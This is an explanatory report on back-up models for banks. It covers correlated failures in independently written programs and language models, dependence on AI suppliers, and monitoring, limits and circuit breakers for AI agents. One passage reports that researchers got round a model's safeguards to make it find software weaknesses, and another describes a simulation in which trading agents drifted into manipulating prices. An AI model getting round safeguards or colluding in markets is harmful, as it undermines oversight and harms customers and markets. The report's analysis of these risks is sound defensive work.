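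Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot about 180 degrees. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer once the computer rounds the numbers. Yet that mistake made programs fail together on only eight cases. Some programs also failed together because of mistakes that looked unrelated. A bank that compares two models' code for common errors can therefore miss joint failures that show up only when it runs both models on the same cases.

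### The objections and a repetition with AI agents

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment was too small, the testing inadequate and the student programmers' working methods too casual. In their own study of six programs in six languages, they had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

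Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates, though Knight and Leveson conceded that one of those experiments may have used harder test cases. The six-language study had counted identical faults, not joint failures, and had not tested for independence. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programs less room to differ. A later NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities did test for independence and also rejected it.

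The reply is convincing on this narrow point, but the 1986 experiment used only one problem, student programmers, and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson claimed only that failures were not independent for this application, and said explicitly that they were not concluding that N-version programming never works.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which write programs from a description, instead of students. They combined five agent products with 23 AI models and three programming languages, which gave 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the acceptance test, and 27 of those programs never failed in a million cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

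Writing the program in another language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same cases. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many agents calculated the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. A bank that asked AI agents to write a separate back-up like Monzo's would save money, but it could not assume that the new code was free of the old code's mistakes.

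### Why some cases are hard for every version

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why programs written independently can still fail together. They considered a large population of programmers who might each write a program to the same specification. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the share of that population whose programs would fail on it. θ is near zero for easy inputs and higher for hard ones.

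If someone picks two programs at random from this population, both fail on input *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

*p*² + Var(θ),

where *p* is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty. Independence would give *p*² alone. A variance is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard, so separately written programs will on average fail together more often than independence predicts.

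To illustrate this with invented figures, suppose 90% of card payments are easy, such as a weekly shop at the usual supermarket, and 10% are hard, such as a customer's first purchase abroad. Two models each make the wrong decision on 0.5% of the easy payments and 15.5% of the hard ones, and their mistakes are independent within each group.

| Payments | Number | Main model fails | Both models fail |
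|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900,000 | 4,500 | 23 |
| Hard | 100,000 | 15,500 | 2,402 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2,425 |

Each model fails on 2% of payments. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.04% of payments (2% of 2%), or 400 in a million. In fact, both fail on about 0.24%, six times as many. When the main model fails, the back-up also fails about 12% of the time rather than 2%, because most of the main model's failures are on hard payments.

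Adding a third model and taking a majority vote would not necessarily solve the problem. Voting reduces errors on payments that most models get right, but increases them on payments that most get wrong. If three models each fail independently on 60% of some kind of payment, the majority vote fails on about 65%.

The same formula works for periods of time. An hour is hard if a shared data feed is down or customers have suddenly changed their habits. Two models that are each unusable for 2% of the year, or 175 hours, would both be unusable for three and a half hours a year if they failed independently. With the same mix of easy and hard as in the table, the overlap would be 21 hours. The calculation by time matters more when a bank switches to the back-up, because the back-up then decides every payment, not just those the main model would have got wrong.

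### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every version comes from the same population, so the same inputs are hard for every method. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the developers use different methods, each with its own hard inputs. The variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula then becomes a covariance, which measures whether inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. A covariance can be negative, so in theory two deliberately different programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

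In the card example, suppose the back-up uses a different method from the main model. It still fails on 15.5% of the tenth of payments that are hardest for it and 0.5% of the rest, but that tenth only partly overlaps with the main model's hardest tenth.

| Hard payments in common | Both fail, per million payments | Back-up fails when the main model does |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,425 | 12.1% |
| Half | 1,300 | 6.5% |
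| One in ten | 400 | 2.0% |
| None | 175 | 0.9% |

The row with a tenth of hard cases in common matches independence, because chance alone would produce that overlap. With no overlap, the result is better than under independence. But a bank cannot learn from the theory which methods have different hard cases, and a first purchase abroad may be hard for any method that relies on a customer's past payments.

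### Errors that machine-learning models share

A large study of language models, the systems behind chatbots, suggests that machine-learning models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used models' answers from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace and Helm, as well as a further set of models' ratings of how well job applicants' CVs matched vacancies.

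| Data | Models | Task | Shared errors | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 multiple-choice questions | Same wrong answer to 42% of questions both got wrong | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 multiple-choice questions | Same wrong answer to 60% of questions both got wrong | 33% |
| CVs | 20 | 1,800 pairs of CV and vacancy | Correlation between errors of about 0.65 | 0 |

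The 60% does not mean that a back-up fails 60% of the time when the main model does, since it covers only questions that both models got wrong. But other averages in the Helm results allow a rough estimate. Two models typically gave the same answer to 69% of all questions, and to 24% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. If *E* is the share of questions that at least one got wrong, then

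1 − *E* + 0.24*E* = 0.69,

so *E* is about 41%. The two models gave the same wrong answer to 24% of these, or 10% of all questions. As that is 60% of the questions they both got wrong, they must both have been wrong on about 16%. Each model was then wrong on about 29% of questions, and when one was wrong, the other was wrong about 57% of the time. That is twice the rate under independence.

Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In the Helm results, agreement on wrong answers rose by about two percentage points when models came from the same company, and by more than five when a model was one standard deviation more accurate than average. A bank that buys the two best models from two suppliers may therefore get less protection than it expects.

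These measures have limits. Kim and colleagues treat all wrong answers alike, although some are more plausible than others, and good models may agree only on the more plausible ones. In the CV task, they compared the models with human ratings of 450 of the pairs. If the human misjudged an applicant, every model that judged the applicant correctly appears to make the same error, which inflates the correlation. Multiple-choice questions are also very different from card payments.

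Some of the errors credit models make are bad luck. For example, two models that were working properly could both have approved a loan to a waiter who then lost his job when Covid closed restaurants. This shared error does not mean the back-up would be useless if the main model broke down. A bank should therefore also test whether the two models malfunction under the same conditions.

A bank can test whether its main and back-up models fail together by deliberately creating faults in a copy of its own systems. Suppose it blanks 30 data fields one at a time, and the main model's refusals rise sharply in eight of the 30 tests. If the back-up also goes wrong in two of those eight, it fails in 25% of the cases where the bank would need it. With so few faults, the true figure could be from 3% to 65%, but the bank knows which two fields to remove from the back-up. It can easily repeat the test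 after each release. The test cannot reproduce conditions nobody has thought of, such as the first weeks of a pandemic.

### What makes a back-up more independent

A bank can make its back-up different from the main model in four ways, and each has a price.

| What differs | Failures it can separate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Broken feeds, mislabelled outcomes, unrepresentative years | Lower accuracy without a useful input, or a second feed to maintain |
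| Method | Cases that are hard for one type of model | Often lower accuracy, and staff who understand both methods |
| Supplier | A bad update or an outage at one company | A second contract and a second connection to test |
| Team | Slips and mistaken assumptions by one group | A second set of salaries |

The experiments give little support for relying on a separate team alone. Some of Knight and Leveson's students worked about 3,000 miles apart, yet all the shared mistakes in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. The student with the most real-time programming experience made several of the same mistakes as others. A separate supplier helps only if it does not depend on the same source. In the Equifax case, a lender's own scorecard could contain the same wrong inputs as the score the lender bought.

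Giving the two models different data probably matters most for faults like the broken country feed, since a model that does not use the field cannot fail because of it. Using different methods gives little protection if the data are the same, as lenders found in 2020, when their old scorecards and new models had learned from the same calm years. The two models also need to define the outcome differently. If both treat a loan with a payment holiday as good, they learn the same mistake whatever their method.

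Leaving out a useful input makes a model less accurate, so the bank has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Suppose a back-up that uses the shop's country adds one wrong refusal a minute while the country feed works and ten when it is broken. A back-up without the country always adds three. If a share *s* of the main model's failures comes from the country feed, the first back-up adds an average of

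1 + 9*s*

wrong refusals a minute. This exceeds three once *s* is above 22%. If the country feed causes a smaller share of failures, the more accurate back-up is the better choice despite its shared weakness.

Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they simulated a job market. Employers hired the best applicants when each used one of the latest models. These models shared more errors than a random mix did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. The result might be different for a back-up, which a bank uses only after the more accurate model has failed.

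Fully duplicating a system in *N* separate versions costs about *N* times as much as building one, according to Shape of Code. AI agents have reduced the cost of writing code but not of maintaining feeds or keeping staff on call. Knight and Leveson expected most projects to duplicate only their most critical functions. They also recommended looking for the causes of joint failure and changing the design to remove them, as hardware engineers do. A bank could list everything its two models share, such as data feeds, input-preparation code, cloud provider and decision thresholds, and start by addressing whatever has failed most often.

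### The case for an imperfect back-up

A back-up model keeps most of its value even when its failures partly depend on the main model's. In the card example, the back-up gets 17,575 of the main model's 20,000 failures right. If the two models failed independently, it would get 19,600 right, but those 2,025 extra cases are far fewer than the 17,575 it already gets right.

Knight and Leveson's programs also support this view. The counts in their paper imply that when one program failed, another picked at random also failed 1.8% of the time. That is about 36 times the rate under independence, yet the second program would have covered 98% of the failures. This average makes a second program look more useful than it typically was, because one weak program caused half of all failures and seldom failed together with the programs from the other university. A majority vote among three programs cut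 the failure rate from 700 per million cases to 40, compared with about one per million if failures had been independent.

The gain was smaller for the programs that AI agents wrote. A vote among three reduced average failures per million from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence for the method. But one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387. Without it, the average for single programs is 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that program. A bank could have achieved part of this improvement by testing more thoroughly and discarding it.

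Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the research in *Modelling software design diversity*. They conclude that diversity clearly improves reliability, but that experts disagree about how much and the gain is hard to measure for any particular system.

A rough estimate of how often the back-up fails along with the main model is often enough to decide whether to buy it. The £400,000 back-up in the invented example breaks even after ten hours of main-model failure a year if it always works, and after about 11.4 hours if it also fails in 12% of those hours. The bank would make a much more serious mistake by multiplying the two models' small failure rates, concluding that both would almost never fail together, and making no plan for that case.

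Joint failures are also most likely when they do the most harm. If a new type of fraud or a sudden change in spending raises the share of hard payments from 10% to 50%, each model's failure rate rises from 2% to 8%, and the two fail together on 1.2% of payments, five times as many as before. The bank needs a third control for such periods that depends on neither model, such as a low fixed spending limit with phone confirmation for anything above it.

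## Back-ups for language models bought from outside suppliers

A bank that develops its own fraud model can store every version and return to an old one. If it rents a language model, the supplier keeps the model and can withdraw it overnight. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, suspended Claude Fable 5 for all customers worldwide, three days after releasing it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

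Anthropic suspended access because of a US government order. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. The government then applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. This is the company's own account. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended* (2026), a summary by the software company Appwrite, notes that the government had not published its full technical reasons.

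The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) therefore counts 19 days without access. Customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer.

The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so customers could return to an older one, such as Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's account does not name any bank that lost access. Few banks are likely to have depended on a three-day-old model, because their reviews before deployment usually take much longer. The same order would have done far more harm to a bank that had used the model for a year and shut down the system it replaced.

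*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order behind the suspension an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI. Better identity checks would have let many American customers keep access, but they would not have helped a British bank, because most of its staff are foreign nationals under American law. A bank cannot detect such a risk by monitoring the model, which worked normally until Anthropic switched it off.

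Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work. The service passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. A bank that switched back on 1 July without new tests would have been relying on test results from before the filter was added.

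### How much financial firms depend on suppliers

The October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA measures this dependence. Its detailed findings come from the 105 of 196 respondents that answered in full. The table shows these findings as reported by Legal 500 and Lewis Silkin.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| AI systems that came from outside suppliers | 39% |
| The same share among systems that firms rated highly material | 53% |
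| Model-supplier relationships held by the three largest suppliers | 54% |
| Cloud and computing relationships held by the three largest providers | 79% |
| Firms relying on deep technical understanding of systems they built themselves | 77% |
| Firms relying on deep technical understanding of suppliers' systems | 24% |
| Firms relying on suppliers' assurances and contracts for highly material systems | 81% |

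The ten largest respondents accounted for 62% of all highly material systems, so the 53% figure may apply better to them than to a small bank. The relationship figures also count a brief trial and a service with a million requests a day as one relationship each. They show that many firms use the same few suppliers, but they don't measure how much work would stop if one of those suppliers failed.

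Firms rated many of their cloud relationships as highly critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested an exit plan for leaving a supplier. Without a test, a firm may not notice that its plan wrongly allows only a week to arrange a replacement contract or relies on last year's data format, which no longer works.

The FCA's examples of good and poor practice, published a week before the survey, include a firm that built a product around a single AI model and had to redesign the product when that model went out of service, as National Law Review reports. Another firm designed its service so that it did not depend on one provider. The FCA also criticised firms that accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them, which makes the survey's 81% figure less reassuring.

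The FCA's 20 short case studies are only illustrations, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), but a firm remains accountable for AI services it buys. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* describes a global survey that found unresolved friction between firms and suppliers over accountability, and notes that regulators hold the financial firm liable. A contract may entitle the bank to compensation after an outage, but customers will still need their questions answered that day.

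### What replacing a language model involves

In an invented example, a bank refuses a customer's £240 card payment, and the customer sends a message to ask why. An assistant built on a rented language model reads the message, looks up the payment and writes a reply. It can also open a dispute, refund a fee or order a new card. The assistant handles 5,000 conversations a day. If the supplier withdraws the model and the bank has prepared nothing, the bank must complete five steps before it can switch to a second supplier's model. The times in the table are also invented.

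| Step | What the bank has to do | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Open an account and connect to the supplier's computers | 1 |
| Contract and data approval | Agree terms and approve sending customers' messages to another company | 30 |
| Instructions | Rewrite the text that tells the model how to behave | 3 |
| Tools | Connect the model to the bank's programs for payments, disputes and cards | 2 |
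| Retesting | Run stored conversations and check the replies and actions | 10 |

The bank would need 46 days to replace its model if it took the steps one at a time. If it had lost the model on 12 June, the original would have returned almost four weeks before the replacement was ready. A bank that had already signed the contract and opened the account would need 15 days. An older model from the same supplier could take over, perhaps within an hour, if the bank had used it until recently and kept the instructions and test results for it.

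The contract takes longest because it covers much more than price. Lewis Silkin lists the terms firms now focus on, including audit rights, data use and confidentiality, and changes to the model. For a back-up, the bank also needs the supplier to promise enough capacity, since an account that works for ten test messages may not accept 5,000 conversations a day.

The instructions need rewriting because staff will have adjusted them by trial and error to suit one model. Suppose the instructions are to pass customers who seem distressed to a member of staff. The old model passed on 2% of conversations, while the new one treats every complaint as distress and passes on 15%. Staff would receive 750 conversations a day instead of 100. If the new model passed on only 0.2%, staff would not be overloaded, but the bank could fail most of the customers who needed help. The FCA warns against relying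 on language models to recognise vulnerable customers without suitable tests and safeguards, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026).

A language model uses a tool by writing a short instruction in a fixed format, which another program carries out. If a customer disputes a £240 payment and the dispute program takes amounts in pence, the old model would write 24000. A new model that writes 240 opens a dispute for £2.40. The program accepts this as a valid amount, so the error goes unnoticed until the customer receives her money.

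Retesting takes many runs because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If it makes a serious mistake in 10% of its answers to one question, a single run will miss the problem nine times out of ten. The chance of seeing the mistake at least once in ten runs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The bank has to test the whole assistant as well as the model, since a model that answers well on its own may still send the wrong amount to the dispute program.

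Even a bank that has prepared to switch suppliers may find too little capacity, because other customers are switching at the same time. Suppose the failed supplier handled 30% of all requests, and the remaining suppliers handle the other 70% at 80% of their capacity. Their total capacity is 70/0.8, or 87.5% of all requests, so they have room for only another 17.5%. If their existing customers come first, about 42% of the displaced requests get no answer.

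In February 2026, members of the AI Consortium, a forum in which the Bank of England and the FCA discuss AI with outside experts, raised the concern that the concentration of computing capacity and specialist staff could limit firms' response to a disruption (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). A bank can reserve computing capacity in advance, but it then pays for some of it while its main model is working.

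### Why text and actions are harder to monitor than a score

A program can monitor a fraud model by comparing the numbers it produces for today's payments with yesterday's, but a language model's errors are harder to detect automatically. If the assistant tells a customer she has 60 days to dispute a payment when she has 120, the reply can still be polite, grammatical and of normal length. Counting words won't reveal the mistake, and complaints won't rise until a customer who believed the answer discovers it was wrong. The bank also can't simply compare each reply with a stored answer, because two correct replies may have hardly a word in common.

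Chains of actions cause a further problem because small error rates accumulate. If an agent gets each step right with probability *r*, and errors are independent, it completes *n* steps without a mistake with probability

*r*ⁿ.

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, about one in ten of its ten-step tasks will contain a mistake. Each action can also look normal by itself, so the bank has to monitor the sequence. Customers change their addresses and order new cards every day, but an agent that does both on a thief's instructions gives the thief a working card.

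Firms have so far limited this risk by keeping people in charge. In the 2026 survey, 80% of firms that answered in full had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year, but only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, including planned uses. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI decide trades.

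Human approval becomes less useful as the number of actions grows. If the invented assistant takes three actions in each of its 5,000 daily conversations, staff have to approve 15,000 actions a day. At 20 seconds each, that takes 83 hours, and in 20 seconds an approver won't notice a wrong dispute amount without looking up the payment. The FCA warns that manual review can give firms a false sense of comfort while the underlying problem remains. The bank could instead require approval only for the 2% of actions that are large or hard to reverse. Staff could then spend five minutes on each of those 300 actions, which would take 25 hours a day.

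### What a bank can watch instead

A bank can count an assistant's actions more easily than it can judge the quality of its text. If the assistant normally opens a dispute in 4% of 5,000 daily conversations, the bank expects 200 disputes a day, give or take 14. A rise to 6%, or 300 disputes, stands out by the end of the day. In a single hour, the bank would expect about eight disputes normally and 12 or 13 after the rise, a difference that could easily be chance.

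| Signal | Example of an alert | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Actions taken | Disputes rise from 200 to 300 a day | Wrong actions in the usual numbers |
| Limits reached | The assistant uses up its daily allowance for refunds | Many small errors below the limit |
| Sampled answers | Reviewers find wrong deadlines in three of 60 replies | Rare errors, and those that reviewers share |
| Stored questions | Answers to 30 of 200 questions change overnight | Changes in topics that the questions do not cover |

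Limits on agents both warn staff and contain the damage, which matters because agents act quickly. In Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, identified this speed as the main source of new risk. Suppose a fault makes the assistant pay a wrong refund of £50 every two seconds. The bank loses £7,500 if staff respond to an alert after five minutes, and £720,000 if nobody responds for eight hours at night. A limit of £5,000 a day stops the refunds after 200 seconds, even if nobody responds. Once the limit is reached, customers with genuine claims have to wait for a person, so the limit should leave room for an unusually busy day.

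The bank has to read a random sample of replies to judge their text, just as it would sample cases that a model has passed. Reviewers should check each reply against the bank's rules and the customer's record. A second language model could check many more replies, but language models give many of the same wrong answers, so it would probably pass some of the first model's mistakes.

A fixed set of test questions can help a bank detect changes that the supplier did not announce. Each night, a program sends the assistant the same 200 questions and compares the answers with the correct facts and actions. The wording will vary, so the program should check details such as whether the assistant gave the right deadline and requested the right amount. A sudden rise in errors suggests a new model version, a new filter or a fault in the bank's own software. Recording the version name that comes with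 each answer helps to identify the cause but is not enough, because a filter can change while the name stays the same, as happened when Anthropic changed the filter on Fable 5.

Consortium members said in February that suppliers often introduced changes at short notice and that firms had limited control over them. The FCA considers it good practice for firms to obtain notice of significant model changes. With a week's notice, a bank can test the new version on its stored conversations before customers use it.

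The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June set out four steps for handling failures, proposed by one of the Consortium's working groups. A firm identifies the type of failure, detects it through observable signals, decides on the minimum evidence needed for a diagnosis, and applies a control prepared in advance. In the example, the failure is a changed model, the signal is the rise to 300 disputes, and the evidence is the version record and the stored questions.

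The prepared control can restrict what the model does instead of replacing it entirely. The bank could have staff open and handle disputes, and let the assistant keep answering simple questions. This works well when one kind of action has gone wrong, but it doesn't correct wrong deadlines in the assistant's replies. The bank also has to know which agents it has and what each can do, which is why the FCA encourages firms to keep an inventory.

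Legal 500 reports that the FCA has confirmed its rules on reporting major incidents will cover significant AI failures and near misses. A near miss could be when an AI agent tries to pay 1,000 wrong refunds in a day and a limit blocks 900 of them. If the FCA publishes totals, banks could learn how often suppliers' changes cause faults and how long those faults go unnoticed, which the surveys have not measured.

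### Circuit breakers for one firm or a whole market

A circuit breaker automatically halts an activity when a measure crosses a preset limit. When used within a single firm, it is a guardrail, like the £5,000 limit on refunds. In February some Consortium members suggested that firms might need such controls, tailored to each system, for their riskiest new uses of AI. The minutes do not name the speakers, and they record ideas under discussion, not Bank or FCA policy.

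A market-wide circuit breaker would act on many firms at once. The argument for one is that each firm can stay within its own limits while their combined actions do harm. Suppose a million people let AI agents look after their savings, and a rumour about one bank leads every agent to move £5,000 elsewhere within an hour. Each transfer is ordinary, but together they take £5 billion out of the bank. In June, Consortium members suggested that agents that influence customers' behaviour on this scale would need stronger controls, including kill switches.

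凤凰网 describes a simulation at the Wharton business school in which AI trading programs that never communicated could end up manipulating prices by repeatedly reacting to each other's trades. No single firm would see the pattern in its own records. A working group of the Consortium therefore proposed that supervisors should ask whether each firm uses AI safely and whether the wider system can observe, test and contain AI's behaviour. Another group suggested that firms voluntarily report their systems' outputs, which would allow someone to compare them across firms.

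The main objection is that a stop can block things people need. Some members gave the example of a kill switch that also impedes payments across the financial system. In the savings example, halting every transfer would keep the £5 billion in the bank but also stop rent and wage payments. Delaying only large transfers ordered by agents would do less harm, provided banks can tell which instructions come from agents. The FCA plans to work with firms and AI developers on a framework for agents' identity and authority, which would make those instructions easier to identify.

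Speed is a second difficulty. Members thought agents might act too fast for the usual chain of escalation to work, and that trouble could spread within minutes of a supplier's outage. A committee that needs half an hour to order a stop would act too late. An automatic stop is faster, but a false alarm would interrupt healthy firms along with the faulty ones. Members favoured studying such cases through simulated crises because they did not think anyone could forecast the specific outcomes.

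People disagree about whether AI needs its own market-wide controls. Some members asked whether the risks were new compared with those of older trading programs. Others replied that AI systems behave less predictably and operate on a larger scale. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued in November 2026 that delegating decisions to agents whose aims do not perfectly match the delegator's is an old problem, and he did not call for new rules. The case for limits inside each firm is stronger for now, because few agents can yet make payments or trades and a firm can set such limits on its own.

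### Whether to pay for a second supplier

Whether a second supplier is worth the money depends on what the bank would do without one. If staff had to take over the assistant's 5,000 daily conversations at ten minutes each, the work would take 833 hours a day and cost about £20,800 at £25 an hour. Keeping a second supplier's contract, instructions and tests up to date might cost £150,000 a year. At that price, the second supplier pays for itself if the bank would otherwise lose the assistant for more than about seven days a year, or for 19 days once every two and a half years. However, the bank could not find the 120 trained people needed at short notice, so many customers would have to wait.

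Cheaper back-ups protect against some of the same losses.

| Back-up | What it protects against | When it fails too |
|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same supplier | Withdrawal or failure of the newest model | The supplier's whole service is down |
| Second supplier's model | Failure of one company, or an order against it | The suppliers share a cloud service, or have no spare capacity |
| Model on the bank's own computers | Outages and withdrawals at suppliers | The bank's own computers fail |
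| Fixed replies, forms and staff | Failure of every language model | Too many customers ask for help at once |

An older model from the same supplier would have been enough in June 2026. This kind of back-up costs little, but it is available only until the supplier retires it. A model on the bank's own computers gives the bank the most control, but the bank has to pay for machines and specialists and may have to accept a weaker model. Consortium members noted that models used through a supplier's online service may be harder to replace than those a firm hosts itself.

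Two suppliers offer less protection than they seem to if both run their models in the same cloud. Three companies account for 79% of the cloud relationships in the survey. Suppose each supplier's own service is down for 0.5% of the year and each cloud for 0.1%, and that all these failures are independent.

| Arrangement | Hours a year with no working model |
|---|---|
| One supplier | 53 |
| Two suppliers in the same cloud | 9 |
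| Two suppliers in separate clouds | 0.3 |

The two suppliers fail together almost 30 times as often when they share a cloud as when they use separate ones. A bank should therefore ask both suppliers where their models run and choose separate clouds if the extra cost is small. If it has to use the same cloud, the second supplier is still worth considering because it removes five sixths of the lost time. Neither arrangement helps if the assistant itself runs in a cloud that has failed.

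Ordinary outages may also matter less than rare, long losses of access. One 19-day suspension lasts 456 hours, which is more than the total outage time over eight years at the single supplier's rate in the table. Using separate clouds would not help if an order covered the most capable models of every American company. For that case, the bank needs an older or smaller model that the order does not cover, or staff and fixed replies.

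A second supplier also receives customers' messages, so the bank has another company to check and the messages could be stolen from another place. To keep the back-up ready, the bank could send it 5% of conversations, or 250 a day. Staff would then notice when new instructions work on one model but not the other, and the bank would already have approved the data transfer and tested the tools. The bank would still need to reserve capacity with the second supplier, because moving the remaining 95% of conversations there would multiply that supplier's work for the bank by 20.
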